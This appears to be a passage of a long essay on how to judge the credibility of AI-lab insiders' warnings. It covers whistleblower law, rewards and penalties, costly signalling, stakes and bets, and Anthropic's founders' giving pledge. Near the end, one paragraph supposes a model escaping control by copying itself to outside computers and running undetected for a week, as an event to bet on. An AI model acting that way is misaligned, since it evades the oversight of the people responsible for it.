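Agreement between insiders is easy to overrate because they often don't form their opinions separately. Suppose each signature on July's open letter were 1.05 times as likely if the letter's concerns were justified as if they were not. If the signers had formed their opinions separately, 100 signatures would multiply the odds that the concerns were justified by about 130, and more than 1,000 would make it almost certain. That is too much confidence, because the signers work together, read the same essays and saw who had already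 signed. If three insiders all rely on one colleague's account of a test, a reader has only one piece of evidence. Lemoine's collaborator agreed with him that LaMDA might be sentient, but they had both been reading the same chatbot's replies.

Agreement means more when it comes from people with different information and different reasons to speak. An engineer at a rival lab who has worked on other models would count for more than a teammate, and so would someone who used to dismiss the danger in public. If two such people independently described the same kind of failure in their own labs' tests, that would be stronger evidence than another hundred signatures.

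## Do legal protections and rewards weaken a warning by making it cheaper?

Independent warnings from several insiders give outsiders better evidence than a warning from one insider who makes a large sacrifice. But the sacrifice that makes one person believable can keep others quiet. Whistleblower laws reduce that sacrifice, so they should lead more insiders to speak, though each warning will be a weaker signal.

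### Warnings gained, credibility lost

As an invented example, suppose 100 insiders know of a real safety failure at their labs, and another 100 might report a failure that never happened, because they are mistaken or lying. If they would probably be fired for speaking, 20 of the first group and 5 of the second come forward. If a law protects their jobs, 70 of the first group and 35 of the second do.

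| | High cost | Low cost |
|---|---|---|
| True warnings heard | 20 | 70 |
| True warnings lost | 80 | 30 |
| False alarms | 5 | 35 |
| Share of warnings that are true | 80% | 67% |

Protection brings out 50 more true warnings and 30 more false ones, and a listener should trust each warning a little less.

Investigators can restore most of the lost credibility. Suppose, as in the previous section, that they confirm 80% of true warnings and 4% of false ones. They would confirm 16 true warnings and 0.2 false ones at the high cost, and 56 true and 1.4 false ones at the low cost. A confirmed warning is therefore 99% likely to be true at the high cost and 98% at the low cost. However, the low cost leads to 80 more investigations. At $100,000 each, these would cost $8m and uncover 40 more failures. That is $200,000 per failure, which is cheap if the failure involves a model that could help somebody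 make a biological weapon.

Protection makes lying less risky, so it harms readers more when they can't check a warning, especially one about a private conversation that left no record. Readers would lose little accuracy if people who make distant forecasts were protected, but they would be less sure that the forecasters meant what they said.

### Why complaints rise and fall

Chassang and Padró i Miquel's *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019) models an official who relies on an employee's unverifiable reports to decide when to act against a manager. The manager can threaten to retaliate if the official acts.

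Suppose only one engineer knows that a manager has hidden a failed safety test, and the manager threatens to wreck her career if an inspector ever arrives, which would cost her $500,000. If the inspector comes whenever she complains and never otherwise, complaining costs her $500,000. She keeps quiet, so the manager never has to carry out his threat.

Now suppose the inspector comes after 60% of complaints, and 40% of the time when nobody has complained. Complaining raises the engineer's risk of punishment by only 20 percentage points, an expected cost of $100,000. The threat also becomes expensive for the manager, because he would often have to punish an engineer who had not complained.

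The paper concludes that officials who respond too closely to reports will stop receiving them, so they have to make it harder to tell whether a report prompted their actions. Routine inspections of AI labs would do this, because a visit would no longer reveal that somebody had complained.

The number of complaints is therefore a poor measure of misconduct. If a lab has ten safety failures and employees report 20% of them, regulators receive two complaints. If a new law cuts the failures to five but raises the reporting rate to 60%, regulators receive three complaints, even though there are half as many failures. Complaints could also fall because managers have become better at intimidating staff. If reports from OpenAI's staff drop after the company fired three safety researchers in October 2026, that wouldn't be a sign that the company has become safer. Chassang and Padró i Miquel show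 that officials can still learn from unverifiable reports if they allow for how their own policy affects who reports.

Severe punishment for the accused can also make complaints less informative. Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, model a person in power who might abuse several subordinates. When a conviction brings a heavy penalty, each victim wants to report only if others will. But an abuser who fears the penalty avoids giving several people a reason to accuse him, so each victim suspects that the others have nothing to report. Reports then depend more on what people expect of one another than on what happened, and can become almost worthless as evidence. Pei and Strulovici suggest lighter punishment as one remedy. The problem should be smaller at an AI lab, where several employees can witness the same canceled test, but those employees may still wait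 for one another to report it.

### Paying for information

Legal protection reduces what an insider loses by reporting, and a reward can turn that loss into a gain. A reward paid only if the report is confirmed is worth much more to someone who knows the report is true, so the report can still be credible even though it seems to be the opposite of a costly signal.

Suppose an insider loses $500,000 in pay by reporting and receives $1m if investigators confirm the report. At the confirmation rates above, the expected reward is $800,000 for a true report and $40,000 for a false one, so an honest insider gains $300,000 on average and a liar loses $460,000. Readers can no longer infer that the insider acted from conscience, but they can still infer that he expected investigators to confirm his report. They can draw this inference only about claims that somebody can confirm, so it can't help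 with forecasts of catastrophe.

The evidence mostly comes from fraud. The American False Claims Act lets private citizens sue on the federal government's behalf when it is defrauded, and keep 15% to 30% of what it recovers. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, using about 800 news articles per case to identify who exposed each one. Employees exposed 17%, more than auditors (10%) or the American financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). In health care, where rewards are more often available because the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41%, compared with 14% in other industries. The gap remained after the study adjusted for other differences between industries.

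Legal protection made less difference. After the Enron scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protected employees who reported fraud, but Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the law had any effect. Their data covered only about two years after it passed, so they could have missed a modest effect. Of the 17 employees whose names became public, 14 (82%) said that they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their duties change significantly.

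The 216 cases can't show whether rewards attract false accusations, because the researchers excluded suits that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3m. But in a 2007 version of the paper, Dyck and colleagues concluded that rewards helped expose fraud without increasing frivolous suits.

Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, tested this more directly with 5,138 False Claims Act lawsuits filed between 1994 and 2012. Three appeals court rulings had raised the likely payout for whistleblowers in some parts of the country, so the researchers compared how lawsuits changed there and elsewhere. In the affected courts, whistleblowers filed 6.9% more lawsuits, and the Justice Department investigated the average lawsuit for 36.5% longer. The share of cases that the department joined rose by 3.2%, and the share that settled by 3%. Employees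 were no less likely to report the problem inside the company first.

If higher rewards had mainly attracted opportunists, the quality of cases should have fallen. The settlement figure is less conclusive than it looks, because one ruling also limited the department's power to block settlements, which could have made settlements more common even if the cases were no better. Fewer than 30% of the lawsuits with available court documents ended in a settlement, so many whistleblowers still had a weak case or too little evidence.

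Dey and colleagues also estimated that whistleblowers earned about $6,500 less a year in the long run than similar coworkers at the same company, while their expected reward was about $140,000. So the average whistleblower may have lost no money overall, yet better rewards didn't make the cases worse. Their lawsuits had to survive an investigation, which gives much of the assurance that a sacrifice gives when a claim can't be checked.

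A reward of $140,000 would hardly tempt a researcher at a leading AI lab. At OpenAI, where stock-based pay averaged $1.5m a year, it would equal about five weeks of that pay. California's SB 53 offers whistleblowers no share of fines, and even 30% of its largest fine for a single violation, $1m, would be only $300,000.

Texas McCombs' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a model by Zheng in which very large rewards lead companies to share less information with their own staff, so fewer employees know enough to report anything. AI labs already restrict access to their most sensitive projects, and the prospect of a $50m reward for an informant might lead them to restrict it further. But moderate rewards seem to discourage wrongdoing. A study by Lee, summarized in Chicago Booth Review, found that exposure to state reward laws reduced a company's probability of accounting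 fraud by 7%.

### What moved thirty whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines why people report wrongdoing. Its 30 cases were drawn at random from public lists of well-known whistleblowers. They date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries.

At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, usually alongside others. At least a third also had a grudge, and 27% had a financial motive. Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case, because whistleblowers have a reason to describe themselves as principled. Money may have mattered little because it was seldom on offer. Only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them.

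Employers retaliated against between 57% and 67% of those who spoke up. Speaking up hurt the careers of between 43% and 57% and helped the careers of at least 17%. At least 43% feared retaliation, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on their report. Legal protection doesn't remove that doubt, so a government that wants more warnings also has to show that it investigates them.

The sample includes only famous whistleblowers who succeeded, so it can't show how many people stayed silent or how often whistleblowers are wrong. It does show that a person with a grudge can make a report that matters. Evidence of a bad motive therefore shouldn't end an inquiry into a checkable claim.

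Beri and Baker want the government to pay AI whistleblowers a larger share of any fine than the 10% to 30% that the SEC pays. They argue that the number of false reports matters less than how many succeed. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and gave awards to 47 people. Many of the other tips may have been true, since awards can take years and require a successful case. But critics say the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sort through the tips, which is about 500 tips each even with 50 people. If an AI office were as short of staff, true warnings would go unread, and insiders would have good reason to doubt that reporting was worth it.

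### The right to warn

In the 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to make warnings less risky for the people who give them. They wanted companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to stop punishing critics by withholding vested equity, as OpenAI had threatened to do to Daniel Kokotajlo. They also wanted an anonymous way to take concerns to a company's board, regulators and independent experts. They asked companies to let staff discuss risks in public, as long as the staff protected trade secrets, and not to retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

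Most of the six anonymous signers still worked at OpenAI, so readers couldn't identify or question the people with the most recent knowledge of the company. Anonymity meant that these signers took less risk than the others, and it also made their signatures weaker evidence. But it may have been the best evidence that the request was justified, since they evidently thought it would be dangerous to add their names.

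Platformer found only one specific complaint in the New York Times article that accompanied the letter. Kokotajlo said some OpenAI employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it, but reportedly acknowledged soon afterward that it had tested an early version without the planned safety review. If so, the one checkable claim held up. Platformer also complained that the signers hardly described what safe development would look like, and predicted that people would read their existing beliefs about AI risk into the letter.

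The signers' final request would have helped readers most, because it covered the confidential details that would let others check a warning. Companies also had more reason to refuse it than the other requests, because an employee could be wrong about whether a secret revealed a danger, and competitors would still learn the secret.

### Whom the law protects

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert review that California's governor requested, named whistleblower protection as one of the main ways to make AI companies more transparent. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some insiders. Under the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), a developer of the most advanced models may not use a contract to stop certain employees from reporting dangers, or retaliate against them for doing so. These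 employees must have "reasonable cause" to believe what they report, and can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes two levels of protection. Any employee under a California contract is protected when reporting that a company has violated SB 53. Only "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk involving a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1bn in damage.

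Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. To use it, an employee needs only to believe in good faith that the information reveals a danger, according to the summary in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*. Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law* reports that Lawrence Lessig, the law professor who represented former OpenAI employees in 2024, argues that this lower standard would be simpler for employees in general. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the narrow definition of a covered employee and the lack of proper remedies. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, also find the text inadequate but think the state could fix much of this by interpreting it generously.

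SB 53's list of protected reports doesn't include public posts. Jacob Coxon's thread would probably have failed every test for protection, since he worked on pretraining, described no violation and wrote to the public instead of an official. The law therefore leaves public warnings about as risky as they were, and makes it less risky to report to people who may be able to check the claims. SB 53 gives readers no reason to discount the next resignation thread.

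Federal law has no equivalent for AI insiders. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would protect employees and contractors who report AI dangers or violations of federal law to regulators, Congress or their employer. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026), a guide from a California legal publisher, described federal proposals as "stalled" in January, and nothing suggests Congress has passed the bill since.

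From August 2, 2026, the AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. Unlike SB 53, it also protects public disclosure in some cases, such as when authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. But because it is about breaches, it may do little to protect a researcher who thinks a legal project could end in catastrophe. Dey and colleagues note that the directive doesn't require member states to offer rewards.

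### Punishing lies without punishing mistakes

Suppose that 15 of the 35 false alarms in the earlier example were honest mistakes and 20 were lies. A penalty for knowingly false reports would deter most of the liars, but it might also deter a tenth of the honest speakers, who fear that nobody will believe them.

| | High cost | Low cost | Low cost, with a penalty for lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| True warnings | 20 | 70 | 63 |
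| Honest mistakes | 3 | 15 | 14 |
| Lies | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| Share of warnings that are true | 80% | 67% | 80% |

With the penalty, warnings are as credible as they were at the high cost, and outsiders hear three times as many true ones. This works because the penalty meets the separating condition. It falls mainly on people who know they are lying, while a high cost for everyone also falls on honest speakers.

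The penalty has to depend on what the speaker knew. Suppose a state fined insiders $1m whenever investigators couldn't confirm their reports, and investigators missed 20% of true reports. Honest insiders would face an expected fine of $200,000 for reporting, and many would keep quiet again. If the state had to prove a deliberate lie, it might catch 30% of liars and wrongly punish 1% of honest insiders. The expected fine would then be $300,000 for a liar and $10,000 for an honest insider.

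Existing law already distinguishes to some extent between mistaken warnings and dishonest ones. The EU directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe their report, even if it turns out to be wrong, and requires member states to penalize those who knowingly report false information. In the United States, knowingly lying to a federal agency about a material fact is punishable by up to five years in prison. One condition of SB 53's protection is that the employee has reasonable cause to believe in the danger, so a company can still fire someone who invents one.

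The difference between Lessig's good-faith standard and "reasonable cause" therefore matters mostly for sincere people with weak evidence. Blake Lemoine, who believed that Google's chatbot was sentient, would probably meet the good-faith standard but might not have reasonable cause. The good-faith standard makes sense inside a company, because a colleague can often check the claim in an afternoon. Requiring some evidence for reports to the state still puts a small burden on people who haven't looked hard at what they are alleging.

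A criminal penalty for lying can add little credibility to a forecast that AI will cause a catastrophe within ten years. A prosecutor would have to prove that the speaker didn't believe the forecast, and nobody could show in time that it was false.

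## How could an insider make a warning costly on purpose?

A penalty for lying makes warnings more credible because honest people seldom face it. An insider can get much of the same effect without a new law by attaching a penalty to his own warning, as long as it applies only if the warning turns out to be false.

Suppose an insider is 80% sure that his company will release a model by the end of June without finishing its planned safety tests. He says so in public and commits to giving up $1m if he is wrong. His expected loss is $200,000, while a bluffer who thinks the same claim has only a 20% chance of being true would have an expected loss of $800,000. If each instead had to give up a fixed sum whether or not the claim came true, as people do when they forfeit shares by resigning, the sum would have to be $800,000 to deter the bluffer as strongly. The honest insider would lose all of it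 too.

People who couldn't face a large sacrifice may still be able to risk a stake. The insincere insider in the earlier example would pay up to $500,000 for attention, so deterring him takes a fixed price above $500,000 or a stake above $625,000. The honest insider expects to lose only $125,000 of that stake. A sincere colleague who would pay no more than $200,000 to be heard would therefore keep quiet at the fixed price but speak with the stake, provided he has $625,000 to put up.

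Betting on a claim, unlike forfeiting shares, shows how likely the speaker thinks the claim is to be true. An overconfident insider will bet as readily as a well-informed one, but will lose more often.

### Sunk costs and tied hands

Political scientists have studied this choice because governments need to make their threats and promises believable. In 1997 James Fearon distinguished two ways to do this. A sunk cost signal brings the speaker a loss at once, whatever happens later, while a tied-hands signal brings a loss only if he turns out to be wrong or backs down. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) traces the distinction to Spence, who in 1976 separated activities that cost the seller money from contracts that depend on what the buyer later discovers. The landlord's refund clause is a contract of the second kind.

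Quek noticed that Fearon's two signals differ both in when the speaker bears the cost and in whether it depends on what he does later, so two other combinations are possible. An installment cost is a fixed cost that the speaker will bear later. A reducible cost is one that he bears now but can recover by doing what he said he would. The table applies all four signals to an insider, who can recover a reducible cost if his warning comes true.

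| | He pays whatever happens | He pays only if he is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Now** | Sunk cost: he resigns and forfeits shares | Reducible cost: he deposits money and gets it back if the warning comes true |
| **Later** | Installment cost: he gives up lab salaries for the next five years | Tied hands: he will owe money if the warning proves false |

Quek tested how people react to these signals with 1,707 American adults recruited online in December 2017. They read about a Country X that threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory, and rated how likely X was to carry out the threat. The threat cost X 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". A cost of 10 made the threat more believable under all four mechanisms, but a cost of 2 did so only when X would get the money back by fighting.

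By analogy, readers might be more convinced by a small deposit that an insider gets back if he is right than by a small donation. But the participants judged imaginary countries from a few lines of text, and the experiment measured their beliefs, which may not match who was honest. Country X also decides whether to fight, whereas an insider usually can't make his forecast come true.

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applied the four mechanisms to AI. For example, a public promise to test models ties a company's hands, and money spent on testing facilities is a sunk cost. Long-term monitoring of the chips in data centers is an installment cost. Research into models that people can interpret is a reducible cost, because the company may earn the money back. One case study, on how companies release language models, describes how Anthropic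 gave up a head start in 2022 by holding back its chatbot Claude.

CSET warns that companies may not think about these costs the way governments do. A public promise binds a company or an insider only if somebody notices when they break it and can punish them for it.

### Seven ways to raise the price

An insider can make a warning costly in several ways. The best would hurt a liar more than an honest person, be hard to undo, let other people verify it, and depend on a specific claim.

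| Method | Costs a liar more? | Can he undo it? | Can others verify it? | Depends on a specific claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sworn testimony or signed complaint | Yes, if someone can prove the lie | No | Testimony yes, complaints often not | Yes |
| Dated public forecast | A little | He can explain it away | Yes, if the terms are clear | Yes |
| Wager, or stake that a third party holds | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
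| Shares given away for good | No | No | Yes, with documents | No |
| Shares in escrow | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Speaking under his own name | Somewhat | No | Yes | Only if the statement is specific |
| Joint pledge to resign | No | Usually | Partly | Yes |

An insider who testifies under oath or signs a complaint to a regulator risks prosecution if he lies, and he has to state facts that an investigator can check. The public can read testimony, but regulators often keep complaints confidential, so "I have filed a complaint" is cheap talk to most people. A lawyer or journalist who has seen the complaint could confirm that it exists. Formal testimony adds much less credibility to an opinion, because no prosecutor could have shown that William Saunders didn't believe what he told the Senate about the AI race.

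A forecast is riskier for the forecaster when it has a date. Jacob Coxon said things could be out of control by the end of 2027, but nobody has agreed on what that would look like, and "could" fits any outcome. A better forecast names an event, a deadline, a probability and a person who will decide whether it happened. Even then, a forecaster with many followers loses little by being wrong once.

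An insider can make exaggeration costly by agreeing to a payment that depends on the probability he states. Suppose he agrees to pay $1m multiplied by the square of the gap between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Forecasters call this squared gap the Brier score. If he thinks the chance is 30% and says so, he expects to pay $210,000. If he says 90% to get more attention, he expects to pay $570,000. His expected payment is lowest when he states the probability he believes, and it rises faster the more he exaggerates.

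An insider who can't yet publish details could post a cryptographic hash of his forecast. The hash is a short code that reveals nothing by itself, but anyone can later check it against the full text, which he would release once the company had made the facts public. A dishonest person could post hashes of ten different forecasts and reveal only the one that came true, so readers should ask to see all of them.

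An honest insider can expect to make money from an ordinary bet. If he bets $1m at even odds on a claim he is 80% sure of, he expects to gain $600,000, while a bluffer who thinks the claim has a 20% chance of being true expects to lose $600,000. But few people would bet $1m against an employee who has seen the test results. A one-sided stake, which nobody has to match, is easier to arrange. A lawyer or escrow agent holds the money and returns it if the claim comes true. Otherwise the money goes to a charity, preferably one the insider would never have supported.

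Both arrangements give the insider a reason to make his warning come true. An engineer who will lose $1m unless a model fails a test could make sure it fails. He should therefore stake money only on events he can't influence, and an outsider should judge the result.

Permanently giving away shares costs an honest insider the same as a liar, and it doesn't support any particular claim, but it does address the suspicion that the speaker profits from hype. In 2025, before Anthropic went public, early investor Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake to a nonprofit to avoid making money from it, according to a spokesperson quoted in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

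Shares in escrow can work as a stake, but cash is better. Suppose an insider could sell $1m in shares today and expects their price to halve if his warning comes true. If he puts them in escrow instead, he gets back shares worth $500,000 if he is right and nothing if he is wrong. At 80% confidence he expects to lose $600,000, and the bluffer expects to lose $900,000. With cash, the expected losses were $200,000 and $800,000. Using shares adds more to the honest insider's expected loss than to the bluffer's because the honest insider thinks the price is more likely to fall.

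An insider who speaks under his own name risks much the same retaliation whether he is honest or lying, but if he is lying, colleagues may also contradict him. An insider can keep some of this check on lying, at less risk to himself, by giving his name to a regulator or journalist who confirms his job and access and withholds his name from the public.

Employees could also pledge together to resign if a stated event occurs, such as the release of a model that an outside evaluator says failed the company's own safety standard. Such a pledge could put pressure on a company. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board that fired Sam Altman resigned. He returned within days. Microsoft had offered them jobs, which made the threat easier to believe. Quek similarly argues that a threat to move out after a quarrel is more believable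 from someone who has already packed.

A resignation pledge is weak evidence of danger, though, because signing costs worried employees more than unworried ones, when it should be the other way round. Suppose that resigning would cost each signer $1.5m. A signer who sees a 50% chance that the safety standard will be broken expects to lose $750,000, while one who thinks everything is fine and sees a 5% chance expects to lose $75,000. The pledge may show that the signers care about the standard, but an employee who is sure that nobody will ever break it can sign almost for free.

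Signers would also be tempted to back out. If 49 researchers have left, the fiftieth adds little by following them and keeps his pay by staying. To discourage this, each signer could deposit money that the group shares among those who resign.

### The founders' 80% pledge

Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112bn at the IPO price. If they all meant it, the promise would help answer the suspicion that their warnings about AI are a way to get rich.

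The IPO filing calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and leaves the timing, amounts and recipients open, according to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show*. Infobae adds that the founders could give through private foundations or donor-advised funds, so working charities might not receive the money immediately.

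The promise covers an average of $16bn for each founder. A founder who secretly intended to keep everything would lose nothing by making the promise and only some of his reputation by breaking it. The promise could distinguish him from a sincere founder only if he minded that loss more than giving up $16bn. The filing makes the loss of reputation easier to bear, because he could point to the sentence that says he may change his mind.

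The temptation to break the promise also depends on the share price. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the same promise in October at the last private price, and the cost of keeping it rose by more than $30bn within a month. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, notes that the value of all of Anthropic's planned giving depends on its share price.

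A founder could sincerely promise a gift today and still withdraw it in 2030. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss a similar problem for the United States, which might want to convince rivals that it won't use powerful AI to destroy them. They argue that a signal that would be credible if the sender's aims never changed can fail because aims do change, and great power may itself change them. A binding gift would hold even if the founder later changed his mind. Quek similarly concludes that installments the sender might stop paying may need a tied-hands commitment to support them.

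The founders may have good reasons to delay. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL, and choosing good recipients for $112bn takes time. But an owner can sign a binding contract before transferring anything, as Drake Thomas did when he pledged half of his equity.

The company has gone further than its founders. Faisal reports that it put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the total and worth roughly $74bn in late November, into a fund for public benefit. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company also allots a special class of voting shares almost entirely in proportion to what employees pledge to charity. An employee who pledges therefore gains some influence over Anthropic, which reduces the pledge's net cost.

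Many of the same people have also signed an older pledge, Giving What We Can's promise to donate 10% of their income. The signers include at least 50 current and former Anthropic employees, among them Evan Hubinger and Jacob Coxon, according to Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026). When a court convicted another signer, the cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud, the organization removed his name from its public list, and it could do little else. Coxon's promise to donate his OpenAI shares has the same weakness as the founders' pledge until he transfers them.

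Even a completed gift wouldn't show that Anthropic's founders are right about AI, because giving money away doesn't depend on any claim about AI. The political scientist Sarah Kreps says in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the real test of the company's mission will come if public benefit "becomes costly". An expensive decision, such as withholding a profitable model because of one particular danger, would be much stronger evidence of how seriously the founders take that danger.

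### Betting on the end of the world

Staking money does little to show that the most alarming warnings are sincere. Suppose an insider puts the chance of human extinction within ten years at 10%, and promises to pay $1m if it hasn't happened by then. He expects to lose $900,000, and a bluffer who sees no danger expects to lose only slightly more, $1m. An ordinary bet is no better, because nobody would be alive to pay the insider if he won.

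Someone who bets on human extinction can't collect after it happens, so in 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky agreed to a bet that paid the pessimist first. Caplan, the skeptic, gave Yudkowsky $100. If AI hasn't wiped out humanity by January 1, 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation.

Ignoring interest, the bet favors anyone who puts the chance of extinction by 2030 above 50%. But it is also a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, so a person with credit card debt could profit from it without believing in the danger. And $200 is too little to show much about what anyone believes.

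A larger bet would reveal more. Suppose a skeptic pays an insider $1m now, the insider owes $2m after inflation in ten years, and money can safely earn 3% a year above inflation. The debt is worth about $1.49m today. An insider who thinks there is an even chance of extinction expects to repay half of that, so he expects to gain about $260,000. A bluffer who expects to repay everything loses about $490,000.

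In a fair bet, the insider who says 10% would repay $1.49m instead of $2m. A bluffer who took that bet would lose only about $110,000. A bet at those odds can't make a 10% forecast very expensive to fake, because someone who says 10% mostly agrees with the skeptic about what will happen.

The skeptic also needs to know that the insider will have the money in ten years. A locked deposit wouldn't work, because the insider couldn't spend it before the catastrophe. A claim on his house would work better, since he could live there in the meantime. If he holds lab shares, his debt should be a share of his future wealth. Patell and Guest observe that sums that look very large today may look trivial if AI makes the economy grow enormously. An insider whose shares rise tenfold would barely notice a $2m debt, and if AI goes badly he will never pay it.

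Bets on intermediate events avoid most of these problems. An insider who expects AI to escape human control should expect earlier events, such as a model copying itself to outside computers and running there for a week before anyone finds it. The insider and a skeptic can bet on whether that will happen by the end of 2028, when both will probably still be alive to settle the bet.

Readers can also learn about the risk of extinction from the outcome of such a bet. Suppose a reader puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, and thinks that an escape of this kind would happen by 2028 in 90% of the futures that lead to catastrophe and 40% of the others. If it happens, the estimate should rise to about 11%, and if it doesn't, it should fall to about 1%. The two sides need to give the event very different probabilities, because neither will learn anything from an event they both expect.

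### Legal limits and ruinous stakes

The details that make a forecast easy to settle may also be confidential. An insider who bets that his company will skip a named test reveals that the test exists, and he can lose his job and face a lawsuit even if he is right. Whistleblower laws may protect him if he reports the facts to a regulator, so he could do that and bet publicly on a vaguer claim, such as that the company will announce an investigation by a certain date.

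Betting on confidential information can break the law, especially if the insider trades shares or prediction-market contracts. Courts in many American states won't enforce private bets. A binding promise to donate money if a forecast fails may be safer than a wager, though the insider should ask a lawyer first.

Very large stakes also hurt honest people more than they seem to. Suppose again that losing the same fraction of one's wealth hurts equally at any level. If the engineer with $1.2m from the earlier example is 80% sure of his claim and stakes $1m, the risk is as bad for him as a certain loss of about $360,000, well above the $200,000 he expects to lose on average. For a bluffer with the same wealth, the equivalent loss is about $910,000, or 2.5 times as much. With a stake of only $200,000, the equivalent losses are about $43,000 for the engineer and $163,000 for the bluffer, a ratio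 of 3.8. The smaller stake therefore distinguishes them more efficiently, and it doesn't threaten to bankrupt anyone who makes an honest mistake.

If insiders had to risk ruin to give a warning, most of those who aren't rich or reckless would stay silent, so readers should ask for the smallest stake that a bluffer would refuse.

Supporters can help by paying the costs that fall on everyone who speaks, such as legal fees and months without a salary. This does little to weaken the signal if the insider has also staked money on a specific claim. But supporters shouldn't cover the stake itself, because a bluffer could then make the same claim without risking any money.
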